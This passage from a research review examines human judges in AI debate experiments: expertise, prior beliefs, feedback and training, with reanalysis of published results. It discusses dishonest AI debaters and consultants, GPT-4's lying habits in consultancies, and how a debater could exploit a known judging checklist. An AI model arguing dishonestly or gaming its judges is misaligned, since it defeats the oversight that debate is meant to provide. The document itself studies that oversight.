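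The lack of a benefit is also hard to interpret because overall accuracy was about 52%. If most people are close to guessing, even a good measure of skill will predict little about who is accurate. The sample was also small. Comparing two groups of about 80 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 22 percentage points, so experienced judges could have been 10 points better and the experiment could have missed it.

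Participants also rated themselves. Someone who has judged two school debates may report more experience than a cautious person who has judged ten, and neither number measures how well they judged. Familiarity with a trick is especially easy to overstate, since most people recognise the idea of unnecessary jargon. Liu and colleagues found that self-reported familiarity made no difference to whether people sided with the debater using the trick (odds ratio 1.00 per point on the seven-point scale, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). The interval rules out a large effect per point, so this is stronger evidence than the accuracy result. It suggests that experimenters shouldn't rely on people who say they know the tricks.

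The experiment did not test subject knowledge, because the crimes were fictional and no one could have known more about them than anyone else. It gives no reason to think that a surgeon would judge a debate about surgery poorly.

### The case for experts and the case for lay judges

Subject experts can check more claims themselves, and they know which of the others to question. They may also be less biased. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell mention evidence that expertise in a field reduces bias. *Confirmation bias* likewise suggests that the bias it observed may not extend to expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate. And if developers would hire experts to supervise an AI system, an experiment with lay judges could make debate look worse than it would be in practice.

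The main argument for lay judges is that they preserve the gap in expertise between judge and AI system. An expert supervising an AI system that knows more than anyone would be in roughly the position of a lay person today, so testing lay judges on questions that experts can answer imitates the future problem. Researchers call this arrangement sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between that of the judges and that of the experts who know the answers. Using experts as judges would close the gap unless the questions were hard even for them, and then someone else would have to supply the answers.

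Some questions also require expertise in more than one field. Irving and Askell give the example of whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which involves both medicine and law. A surgeon judging that debate would be a lay person on the legal questions, and might not realise when an argument went beyond their expertise.

Irving and Askell also cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. This is a useful warning against choosing judges by their credentials, but it may not apply to debate. Forecasters predict events that may be close to unpredictable, so extra knowledge adds little accuracy and may make them overconfident. Many debate questions already have an answer, which subject knowledge can help a judge find. Each side in a debate also has a reason to challenge an expert judge's mistaken assumptions, whereas a forecaster working alone might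 never hear the objections. It is unclear, though, whether expert judges would listen.

Experiments with AI judges suggest that debate may help most when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve a problem in code, logic or mathematics. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. This is not quite debate, because the critic was free to agree. On coding problems, a medium-sized judge was 7.6 percentage points more accurate with this method than with consultancy. A much smaller judge gained 0.6 points, which could be chance. The weakest judges summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Judges that were already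 as good as the critic at spotting wrong solutions did not benefit either.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges on their science and technology questions. Debate reduced the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5% and raised that of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. It may also have slightly reduced the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, which they suspect was too close in ability to the debaters. They call this interpretation tentative because they did not directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

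If people follow the same pattern, experts might gain little from debates on questions they can already answer and a lot from debates on questions slightly beyond them. But a small AI model is a poor stand-in for a lay person, who can do arithmetic and look things up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026), a paper on the same research, is mainly about producing better training labels, not helping human judges.

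No debate experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used subject experts as judges. Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts, Rahman and colleagues chose people by their beliefs about COVID-19, and Liu and colleagues recruited members of the public. Whether experts judge debates better than lay people therefore remains untested.

An experimenter could test the effect of expertise by having lawyers and surgeons judge debates about both law and surgery, so that each group is expert in one subject and lay in the other. If lawyers did better on law and surgeons on surgery, the difference could not be due to one group being cleverer or more careful in general. Each group would also need to answer some questions without a debate, so that the experimenter could separate what the debate added from what the judges already knew.

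### Questions on which experts disagree

All of these comparisons depend on an answer key, which experts often supply. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on what is correct in crisp tasks, such as checking whether a proof is valid, but reasonable experts may disagree on fuzzy ones, such as judging what a research paper implies for the safety of an AI system. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because a larger panel of experts would repeat the error.

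They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves. If a debate experiment in 1880 had used the consensus of physicists as its answer key, a judge persuaded that there was no aether would have been right but marked wrong. Experts would have scored very well because they shared the belief that the key was based on.

Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because of new experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test. They also argue that developers cannot rely on it when deciding whether an advanced AI system is safe, because the first serious mistake might be catastrophic.

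The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use only questions on which experts agree. Irving and Askell proposed this for debates between experts, though they acknowledged that agreement only approximates the truth. Someone still has to check that the experts agree. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements and list the lack of review by subject experts as a limitation. This restriction also excludes the fuzzy questions for which supervisors may need debate most. A judge who does well on settled points of contract law might do badly on a dispute that divides lawyers.

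Experimenters can also score judges against the spread of expert opinion. Suppose seven of ten experts favour the first answer. The experimenter picks one expert at random, treats their answer as correct and applies the logarithmic rule from New York University. A judge does best by reporting 70%, which earns an average of −0.88 before any penalty for length. A judge who always says 50% gets −1, so the best possible judge scores only slightly better than one with no opinion. More importantly, this method measures how well the judge predicts expert opinion. If a debate revealed that the seven were mistaken, a judge who was persuaded by it would score lower.

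Experimenters can score judges on some unresolved disagreements by waiting for new evidence. Judges could evaluate debates about whether a published result will hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiment, and the experimenter could score them when the new result arrives. Forecasting tournaments use the same method. It is slow and works only for disputes that evidence will settle.

Disputes about values may never be settled in this way. Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one a person would give with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out. Nobody can observe that answer, but experimenters could approximate it with the conclusions of a second group given far more time and information, then check whether debate moves ordinary judges towards those conclusions. If the second group remains divided, a judge who reports that the question is unsettled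 has given a better verdict than one who confidently picks a side. Irving and Askell similarly want AI systems to choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or to leave the matter to further human deliberation. Judges who are forced to name a winner cannot report that a question is unsettled, so experiments on disputed questions should at least let them report a probability.

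## Judges who already hold a view

Even when experts agree on an answer, judges may already have their own opinion. The story experiments mostly avoided this by using obscure plots that nobody had a view on. Judges rarely come to real questions without a view. Someone judging a debate about vaccines, for example, has probably read and argued about them and decided whether to get one.

A judge who already holds the correct view may score well without help from the debate, while one who holds a mistaken view may dismiss good arguments against it. To study this, an experimenter needs questions that divide people but have a known answer. Carro and colleagues point out that these requirements conflict, because the topics people have the strongest views on often lack an agreed answer.

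Two experiments dealt with this conflict differently. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong beliefs and experts have checked many factual claims. Carro and colleagues chose technologies that few people know much about, to test judges with weak beliefs.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, which records whether people are for or against COVID-19 vaccines. They surveyed 650 people on where the virus came from, whether the vaccines were safe and effective, and whether masks gave real protection. The team shortlisted 158 people for clear and consistent answers and demographic balance, then kept 68 who had taken enough time and answered thoroughly. Half of the 68 held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made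 and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They first answered true or false and rated their confidence. They then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o, and answered again. The debaters and consultant could cite sources, but the judges could not open them.

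| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the differences between final accuracy in debate and final accuracy in consultancy. Measured from their own starting points, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics could also be due to chance. One caption gives p < 0.01 for it, but the text gives p = 0.2, which fits the number of sessions much better. A test of whether debate's lead over consultancy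 differed between the two groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

The groups differed mainly in how they responded to dishonest consultants. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges gave it up in 46 of 76 sessions (61%) and sceptics in 25 of 64 (39%). Both groups usually gave up a wrong answer when an honest consultant challenged it (78% and 72%). People who distrust official advice may also distrust a confident AI consultant, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

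Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy has another possible cause. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the team then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had therefore already practised, as well as being selected for their earlier work. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than the consultancy judges', so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Comparing the same 51 people in both protocols would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

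All these figures come from the first version of the paper, in which people judged only COVID-19 claims and AI judges handled the climate claims. AI judges that imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs were right in 78.5% of the COVID-19 debates. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Rahman and colleagues cover both subjects and put debate's lead over consultancy at 4 to 10 points. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably closer to 4. The published abstract also reports the 15.2-point figure for COVID-19 claims.

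Before the debates, mainstream judges were 64% accurate and sceptical judges were 62% accurate. Many of the specific claims, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, have little to do with a person's general attitude to COVID-19. So although the two groups had different outlooks, the experiment did not compare judges who were mostly right at the start with judges who were mostly wrong.

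### True and false beliefs about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements so that a judge's general belief would bear on the specific question. For each of ten topics, they wrote one general pair of statements, one true and one false, and ten narrower pairs. One general pair is that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. In a narrower pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed should find the false statement more plausible.

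The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions, and each participant saw one debate or consultancy. Participants first chose between the two general statements, then between the two specific ones, and rated their confidence in the specific choice. After three rounds of argument and an attention check, those in the main debate condition and in consultancy answered the specific question again.

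The team wanted about half of the judges in each condition to hold the true general belief at the start. The split was usually close to even. When it was not, a script randomly removed responses from the larger group.

| General belief | Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
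| True | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), but the gain within each belief group was not. Judges with the false general belief gained about 24 points and the others about 9, because judges with the false belief had twice as many wrong first answers to correct. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong first answers in each group (13 of 36 for judges with the false belief and 6 of 18 for the others).

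In the COVID-19 debates, mainstream judges corrected 43% of their wrong answers and sceptics corrected 46%. Neither experiment suggests that people with a mistaken or sceptical outlook are harder to correct, though the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Most judges who held a false general belief still answered wrongly after debate. Voting did not solve this. Groups of three in which most members held the false belief were right only 44% of the time, even with votes weighted by confidence.

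"Belief" may be too strong a word for some of these answers. Participants had to choose one of two general statements about subjects such as mirror molecules or exascale computing, with no option to say they didn't know. Some probably guessed and then picked the specific statement that matched their guess. Before the debate, judges with the false general belief rated their confidence in the specific answer at 61 out of 100 on average. The experiment shows that debate can correct tentative opinions, but not whether it can correct convictions people have defended for years.

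Another condition tested whether what judges learned would carry over to a related question. After a debate about American policy, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. Carro and colleagues see signs of transfer because these judges did about as well as those who answered the debated question. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, and 58.4% was not clearly better than guessing.

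### Groups that start from different levels

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% compares the same judges before and after debate, so it does not directly test debate against consultancy. The debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The uneven mix of beliefs in the consultancy group explains little of that gap, because giving the two beliefs equal weight still leaves starting points of 41% for debate and 49% for consultancy.

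Some of the gain may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high score to be followed by one closer to average. Carro and colleagues found that people across all conditions were right 48.5% of the time before hearing any arguments. If the debate group scored 41.3% partly through unlucky guesses, some judges would have changed those guesses on a second attempt, and the group's accuracy would have risen toward the average without any debate. At most, this would explain about 7 of the 16 points. It would explain less if the group had drawn harder questions, because those questions would have been just as hard the second time.

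Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem but gives a weaker result. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. A gap of about 9 percentage points would arise by chance roughly one time in four. Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives a p-value of about 0.03, but this method also counts any rebound from an unlucky start as an effect of debate. Debate judges were also paid more, averaging £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy judges, so they may have read more carefully.

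The published figures allow a more revealing comparison. They show how many wrong first answers judges corrected and how many right ones they gave up:

| Experiment | Protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
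| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |

If judges merely guessed again, they would give up right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones, as judges did in Carro and colleagues' consultancies. In the debates, however, judges corrected wrong answers more than three times as often as they gave up right ones, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in 100. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

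In both experiments, judges kept more of their right answers in debate than in consultancy, but debate corrected no more of their wrong ones. This makes sense, because an unopposed consultant can be very persuasive for either answer. In the COVID-19 consultancies, honest consultants persuaded 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer, and dishonest ones persuaded 51% of those who had started with the right one. In a debate, a judge who starts out right always has a debater defending that answer. The comparison still has the weaknesses of both designs, including selected debate judges in one experiment and unequal pay in the other.

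### How firmly a judge holds the view

A judge's confidence before the debate may matter more than which side the judge is on. Carro and colleagues split their judges into more and less confident groups three times, with cutoffs at the median rating, 50 and 70. Each time, the less confident judges gained about 4 to 5 points more from debate, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 2,000 judges in each group.

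The COVID-19 debates show a larger difference in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues report results for three levels of initial confidence, from which the number of sessions at each level can be worked out:

| Confidence before the debate | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 40) | 60 | 57% | 77% | 62% |
| Moderate (40 to 70) | 159 | 56% | 67% | 50% |
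| Strong (above 70) | 229 | 70% | 71% | 33% |

Judges with low confidence gained 20 points in accuracy, and those with strong confidence gained 1. The confident judges had less room to improve because more of them started out right. But they also corrected a smaller share of their initial errors (33%, compared with 62%), which their higher starting accuracy can't explain. This difference is probably not due to chance, although each judge took part in several sessions, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests.

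The effect may differ in size between the two experiments because a rating of 80 means something different in each. A person can be 80% sure about a vaccine after years of argument, or about exascale computing after ten seconds of thought.

### Excluding, balancing or measuring beliefs

The simplest way to handle judges who already hold a view on a real question is to exclude those with strong opinions. The remaining judges start near 50–50, as in the story experiments, so the debate has more room to show an effect.

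The drawback of excluding judges who already hold a strong view is that they may be the people debate helps least. If Rahman and colleagues had left out every debate in which the judge began with strong confidence, they would have lost half of their sessions. Final accuracy would have barely changed, from 70% to 69%, but the apparent gain from debate would have nearly doubled, from 7 points to 13. That result would apply to undecided people, and experimenters should not present it as an estimate for the public. On a subject like vaccination, undecided people may also be unusual in other ways, such as paying little attention to the news.

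Balancing keeps people with opposing views and gives each side equal weight. If nearly everyone starts out right, debate can correct few people, and the experimenter learns mostly whether it misleads them. A balanced group can show both effects, but its average describes an artificial population. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the gains of 9 and 24 points average about 16 when the groups are equal in size. If 90% of the public held the true general belief and the gains in each group stayed the same, the average would be about 10.

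An experimenter can balance judges by outlook, as Rahman and colleagues did, or by whether their belief is true, as Carro and colleagues did. Balancing by outlook tends to leave out people with mixed views, such as someone who doubts the vaccines but trusts masks. Balancing by truth is impossible outside an experiment, because nobody supervising an AI system on an open question would know which judges had started out right. A supervisor could still recruit people who disagree with one another. Carro and colleagues also discarded surplus responses at random, which wastes data. Keeping every response and giving the larger group less weight produces the same balance.

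The third option is to admit everyone, measure their beliefs first and analyse each belief group separately. Readers can then work out the average for whatever population they care about. This needs a larger sample, because if one person in ten holds a view, a sample of 500 will include only 50 judges who hold it. Confirming that the gains of 9 and 24 points really differ would take about 135 judges in each group, roughly three times as many as Carro and colleagues had. The experimenter should define the groups in advance to avoid chance findings.

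Measuring beliefs first also lets the experimenter prevent unequal starting points. The experimenter can group judges by their first answer, then randomly assign the judges within each group to debate or consultancy, at the same rate of pay. A third set of judges could answer twice with no arguments in between, which would show how much accuracy changes from reconsidering alone.

Giving a first answer may still make judges reluctant to switch. An experimenter can check for this by not asking some randomly chosen judges for a first answer and comparing their final accuracy with everyone else's.

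## Training judges and giving them feedback

The 2019 hope for "superjudges" involved training people as well as selecting them. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for skilled judges, whose verdicts would then be used to train an AI judge. But no debate experiment appears to have compared trained judges with untrained ones, so the case for training depends on groups in which every judge was trained and on experiments with other tasks.

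### How experimenters have prepared judges

At New York University, judges mostly learned on the job. The team explained how the dataset's writers produced the questions, because the task was to pick the answer that the writer had marked as correct. While choosing a probability, the judge saw a bar graph of the score each answer would earn if it was correct. With 90% on one answer, the bars showed −0.15 for that answer and −3.32 for the other, before the length penalty. Moving to 99% would raise the first score by only 0.14 and lower the second by another 3.32, so it would improve the expected score only if the judge was more than 96% sure. The graph let judges see this tradeoff without understanding logarithms.

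The judges also competed on a leaderboard and saw the right answer after every debate. They then filled in a form explaining why they had been right or wrong, and rated their own reasoning from 1 (critical mistakes) to 5 (totally sound). The debaters, who had read the story, also rated the judges' reasoning. These ratings can show when a judge reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

Michael and colleagues wanted participants to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no participant could do better by changing only their own strategy. Time was limited, so they gave immediate feedback to help people adapt quickly. They caution that such feedback may not be available when AI debaters train against AI judges, or when people use debate on real questions.

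Khan and colleagues gave feedback only during the week of easy practice questions, because they wanted to limit learning during the experiment itself.

That week, the recruits also saw an overall score based on the same squared gaps as the Brier score. Like the logarithmic rule, it rewards honesty. A judge who is 70% sure can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, and 0.27 for saying 95%, the highest the software allowed. But the recruits found the score confusing, and many concluded that maximum confidence was always best. The easy questions may have encouraged this belief, since someone who gets 95% of them right loses little by saying 95% every time.

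The team removed the score, told the judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the main experiment, these judges were underconfident in debates, while the New York University judges had been overconfident at the highest confidence levels. The game may have helped, but the two groups judged different debaters, only one group had gone through selection, and a 95% limit on confidence rules out the most extreme overconfidence.

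Online participants get much less preparation. Liu and colleagues gave everyone the same practice round, so they had no unpractised group for comparison. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate. This prevents one debate from influencing the verdict on the next, but it also means they couldn't measure whether judges improve with practice.

### Advice from the review sessions

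The New York University team also held regular group sessions to review debates that had gone wrong. They discussed a story only after every participant had debated or judged it, so that nobody picked up hints about an upcoming debate. By the time the sessions became regular, the participants had a lot of experience with human debates, so they mostly discussed consultancies and GPT-4.

For judges facing a human consultant, the sessions produced this advice:

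- Ask for plenty of evidence, because no opponent will supply what the consultant leaves out.
- Ask the consultant to extend particular quotations, giving line numbers. Choose passages that seem likely to matter, or pick at random from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't covered. Having to explain these passages may force a dishonest consultant into a contradiction.
- Describe a version of the story in which the other answer is right. The consultant will then look harder for evidence against it, which gives more chances to expose a lie.
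- Ask for evidence that disproves the other answer. A request for evidence in its favour makes it easier for the consultant to reply that the story contains none.
- Request one block of text from the beginning of the story and one from the end, using the full allowance of 500 characters.
- Don't trust a consultant merely because they respond to your questions.
- Stay cooperative and hide any frustration.

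Most of this addresses the most common error in consultancies, failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Asking for random passages keeps the consultant from choosing them. But 500 characters is only about 1.8% of an average story, so five rounds of random requests would reveal about 9%. A judge who can guess where the decisive scene is will usually do better by asking for it.

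The advice for dealing with GPT-4 was more specific to the model. Judges learned to request bulleted lists, ask for the text surrounding a quotation, and ask about the answer the model was arguing against, because its replies often revealed when it was being dishonest. They treated few or irrelevant quotations as a sign of dishonesty. They also learned to threaten to vote against the model if it replied with anything except quotations. If it still provided little information, the advice was to consider stopping and reporting low confidence.

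Advice to demand evidence should stay useful for longer than advice about how GPT-4 lies, which will be of little use against a model that lies better. But demanding evidence helps less in a debate, where the opponent already has a reason to produce it. The published advice also barely covers the judges' own most common mistakes in human debates, such as missing a clear argument or misreading the question.

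### Why these experiments do not show that training works

Every judge at New York University received the same feedback, so the 84% accuracy in human debates includes any effect the feedback had. Without it, judges might have scored lower or the same.

Comparing early sessions with late ones can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of changing protocol, because by the time consultancies began in June, some judges had months of practice with debates but none with consultancies. The statistical model that adjusted for who judged what can't separate them either, because it treats a judge's skill as the same in February and August.

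Debaters and judges both received advice in the review sessions, so the debaters were learning too. Accuracy could have risen because honest debaters found better quotations, or stayed level because judges and dishonest debaters improved together.

The judges may also have learned the habits of particular debaters. There were only 19 participants, so the same people met repeatedly, and the software revealed their identities once everyone had completed the feedback form. The form also asked participants to guess who else had taken part. GPT-4 did all the arguing in the 163 AI sessions, so its habits were even easier to learn. A judge who knows how one student bluffs will score better in that experiment, but not necessarily with other debaters.

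The published records could still reveal a large improvement over time. Comparing the earlier and later halves of the 154 human debates would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 16 points, such as from 76% to 92%, but would probably miss a rise of 5 points.

Feedback also teaches calibration slowly. The judges gave 24 wrong verdicts in human debates, little more than one per person, so few people had many mistakes to learn from. Suppose a judge who claims 95% confidence is right only 88% of the time. After 20 such verdicts, there is still a 29% chance that the judge has made at most one mistake, and a perfectly calibrated judge would make one on average.

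Accuracy in static debates was fairly steady across the experiments that Khan and colleagues ran with versions of GPT-4, but this doesn't show whether judges can learn to do better. The judges received no feedback after training, and the questions, prompts and debaters changed between experiments. The samples were also small. The second experiment had only 152 verdicts, divided between debate and consultancy, so the margin of error for debate accuracy was about 7 points.

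Their last experiment shows how much the debaters matter. The team replaced GPT-4 with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, and judges did worse in debates than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, even though any benefit of practice should have been greatest after more than two months of experiments. A researcher who didn't account for the change of debaters might conclude that practice made the judges worse.

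### Practice and examples in other oversight tasks

Two experiments on other ways of checking AI systems give conflicting impressions of training. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether factual claims were correct. Without AI assistance, they were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of experiments. By the third wave, the same pool of raters had more practice and was right 82.7% of the time, which cut the error rate by almost a third.

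That is about the most one could hope for from training debate judges. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison with no unpractised control group, and weaker raters may have left the pool in the meantime. Checking facts also differs from judging a debate, where the judge chooses between two opponents who are each arguing to win.

AI assistance no longer helped the more practised raters. Showing them evidence, which had been the most effective kind of assistance, made no detectable difference in the third wave (p = 0.647). Practice could similarly change the results of debate experiments. Training can't do much for judges who answer questions about an unread story without help, but it might make them better at questioning a consultant, which could shrink debate's lead over consultancy. Experimenters who train judges should therefore prepare them equally well for both protocols.

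*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) directly compares trained and untrained annotators, who read an AI model's written reasoning and predicted whether its final answer would be safe. The trained half, who first studied examples with the correct labels, were 76% accurate, compared with 78% for the untrained half. The trained annotators also agreed with one another less. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.29 with training and 0.50 without.

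The accuracy figures have margins of 7 to 8 points, so the training may have had a modest benefit that the comparison missed. The annotators explained that the reasoning rarely contained a definite sign of what the model would do, and most of those who had the examples found them hard to learn from. Seeing the right answer after a debate may teach judges just as little if they can't tell which argument should have changed their verdict. They could find out by reviewing the transcript with someone who has read the story.

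### Probability training for forecasters

The best evidence that training can improve judgment comes from forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups with and without training, then scored their forecasts of world events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that over four years of tournaments, training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with the control group. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that brief probability training still helped one to two years later.

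Judges and forecasters both turn incomplete evidence into a probability, and a proper scoring rule rewards both for reporting the probability they actually believe. Training that reduces overconfidence may well help with either task. But forecasters also learned to start from how often similar events had happened, which helps in predicting whether a government will fall but is nearly useless in a debate experiment where the answers start out about equally likely. Forecasters can also do their own research and revise their predictions as news arrives, and usually nobody is writing arguments designed to mislead them.

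The gain was also small by the standards of a debate experiment. If training reduced wrong verdicts by 10%, accuracy would rise from 84% to 85.6%. Detecting that increase would take about 7,900 independent verdicts in each group, more than Khan and colleagues collected in all their experiments combined. An experimenter who expects such a small benefit should make a probability score the main outcome, because it can capture improvements in judges' confidence even when their verdicts stay the same.

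### Feedback on predictions of reoffending

Research on predicting crime tests immediate feedback more directly. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) showed online participants short descriptions of defendants and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. Participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. The majority vote for each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts.

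Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and also tested people without feedback. Under conditions like the original ones, people again did about as well as the algorithm. In other sets of cases, algorithms did better, and their lead was particularly large when people received no feedback.

One thing participants learn from feedback in this task is the base rate, meaning how often people reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, someone who always predicts that they won't will be right more than 95% of the time. Participants who expect reoffending to be common can therefore improve a great deal without getting any better at telling which defendants will reoffend. Debate judges can't improve in this way when each answer is equally likely to be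 right.

The information in these cases is also more repetitive than in debates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that criminal risk tools typically use a small set of facts, such as age, criminal history and employment. After 50 defendants, a participant has had 50 chances to learn how age relates to reoffending. In debates about science fiction stories, the decisive quotation in one story doesn't help a judge with the next. The patterns that recur in debates are more abstract, such as a debater repeatedly avoiding an objection, and a judge may need help to notice them.

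These experiments suggest that removing feedback can make people appear less capable. This matters when comparing debate studies, because New York University's judges had feedback throughout and Khan and colleagues' judges did not. The experiments don't show how much feedback helped the New York University judges.

### Training people to detect lies

Lie-detection experiments resemble consultancy more than debate, since the participant usually hears one person and decides whether to believe them. *Does training improve the detection of deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training improved accuracy by about 0.33 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

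In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but the recognition of truths by only 0.06. This matters for consultancy because a judge has to do both. Judges at New York University were wrong mostly because they believed dishonest human consultants, so more suspicion might have helped them. When GPT-4 was the consultant, they already did worse if it was honest, and more suspicion could have lowered their accuracy.

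General suspicion is less useful in a debate. One of the two debaters is always defending a wrong answer, and distrusting both equally doesn't help the judge tell which one. Training has to make judges better at comparing the two.

Hauch and colleagues found that training had larger effects when it taught people to examine what a speaker said, and only small ones when it taught them to watch behaviour or simply gave them feedback. This is mildly encouraging for written debates, where judges have only the words. However, the cues in these studies come from people describing events, and an AI debater may not produce them. A judge might do better to practise checking whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it.

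### Checklists in court

Court judges, like debate judges, hear two sides that both want to win, so Liu and colleagues look to the courts for ways to protect debate judges from rhetorical tricks. They cite *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), which documented intuitive errors among trial judges and proposed remedies including checklists. According to Liu and colleagues, checklists and similar aids have reduced differences between judges' decisions.

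Judges can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, since they may all adopt the same bad rule. Courts rarely learn for certain whether a verdict was right, so consistency is often easier to measure than accuracy. A debate experiment has an answer key, so researchers can measure accuracy directly.

Risk assessment tools provide some evidence about structured aids, because the simpler ones work much like checklists with points. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial release decisions, uses nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend or miss a court date has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not, and guessing would give 0.5. The scores are therefore informative,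 but the tools have had at most modest effects on what court judges decide, and judges often override them.

A checklist for debates could fail in the same two ways. Its items might not distinguish true answers from false ones, or judges might ignore it. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence for each side, the logic of the arguments and the replies to objections before they decide. These are sensible questions, but Liu and colleagues haven't tested whether answering them improves verdicts. AI debaters could also exploit a known checklist. If judges reward a reply to every objection, a dishonest debater will learn to reply to each one, whether or not the reply answers the objection.

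### A randomised trial of training

To test whether training works, an experimenter has to randomly assign judges to a trained group or a control group. Both groups should get the same instructions, pay and practice debates, and spend the same amount of time. After each practice debate, the trained group would see the right answer and an explanation of which argument or quotation should have decided the debate. They would also do calibration exercises. The control group would spend that time judging more practice debates without seeing the answers. Any later difference between the groups would then be due to the training, not to longer hours or higher pay.

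Practice questions should be easier than the final test questions. In real use, supervisors can train judges only on questions that somebody has already answered, but the judges' skill needs to carry over to harder ones. Khan and colleagues chose easy practice questions for this reason.

The final test needs new stories, so that judges can't use remembered facts, and new debaters, such as a different AI model, so that judges can't rely on the habits of debaters they know. Judges should get no feedback during the test. To check whether judges learned the debaters' habits in training, the experimenter could add some new stories argued by the training debaters. If the trained group does better only on those stories, it has learned those debaters' habits rather than how to judge debates in general.

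Both groups should read the same finished transcripts, so that neither gets easier debates by luck. This tests how well judges weigh arguments, but not how well they ask questions. Most of the advice from the New York University sessions was about questioning, so testing it would require live sessions.

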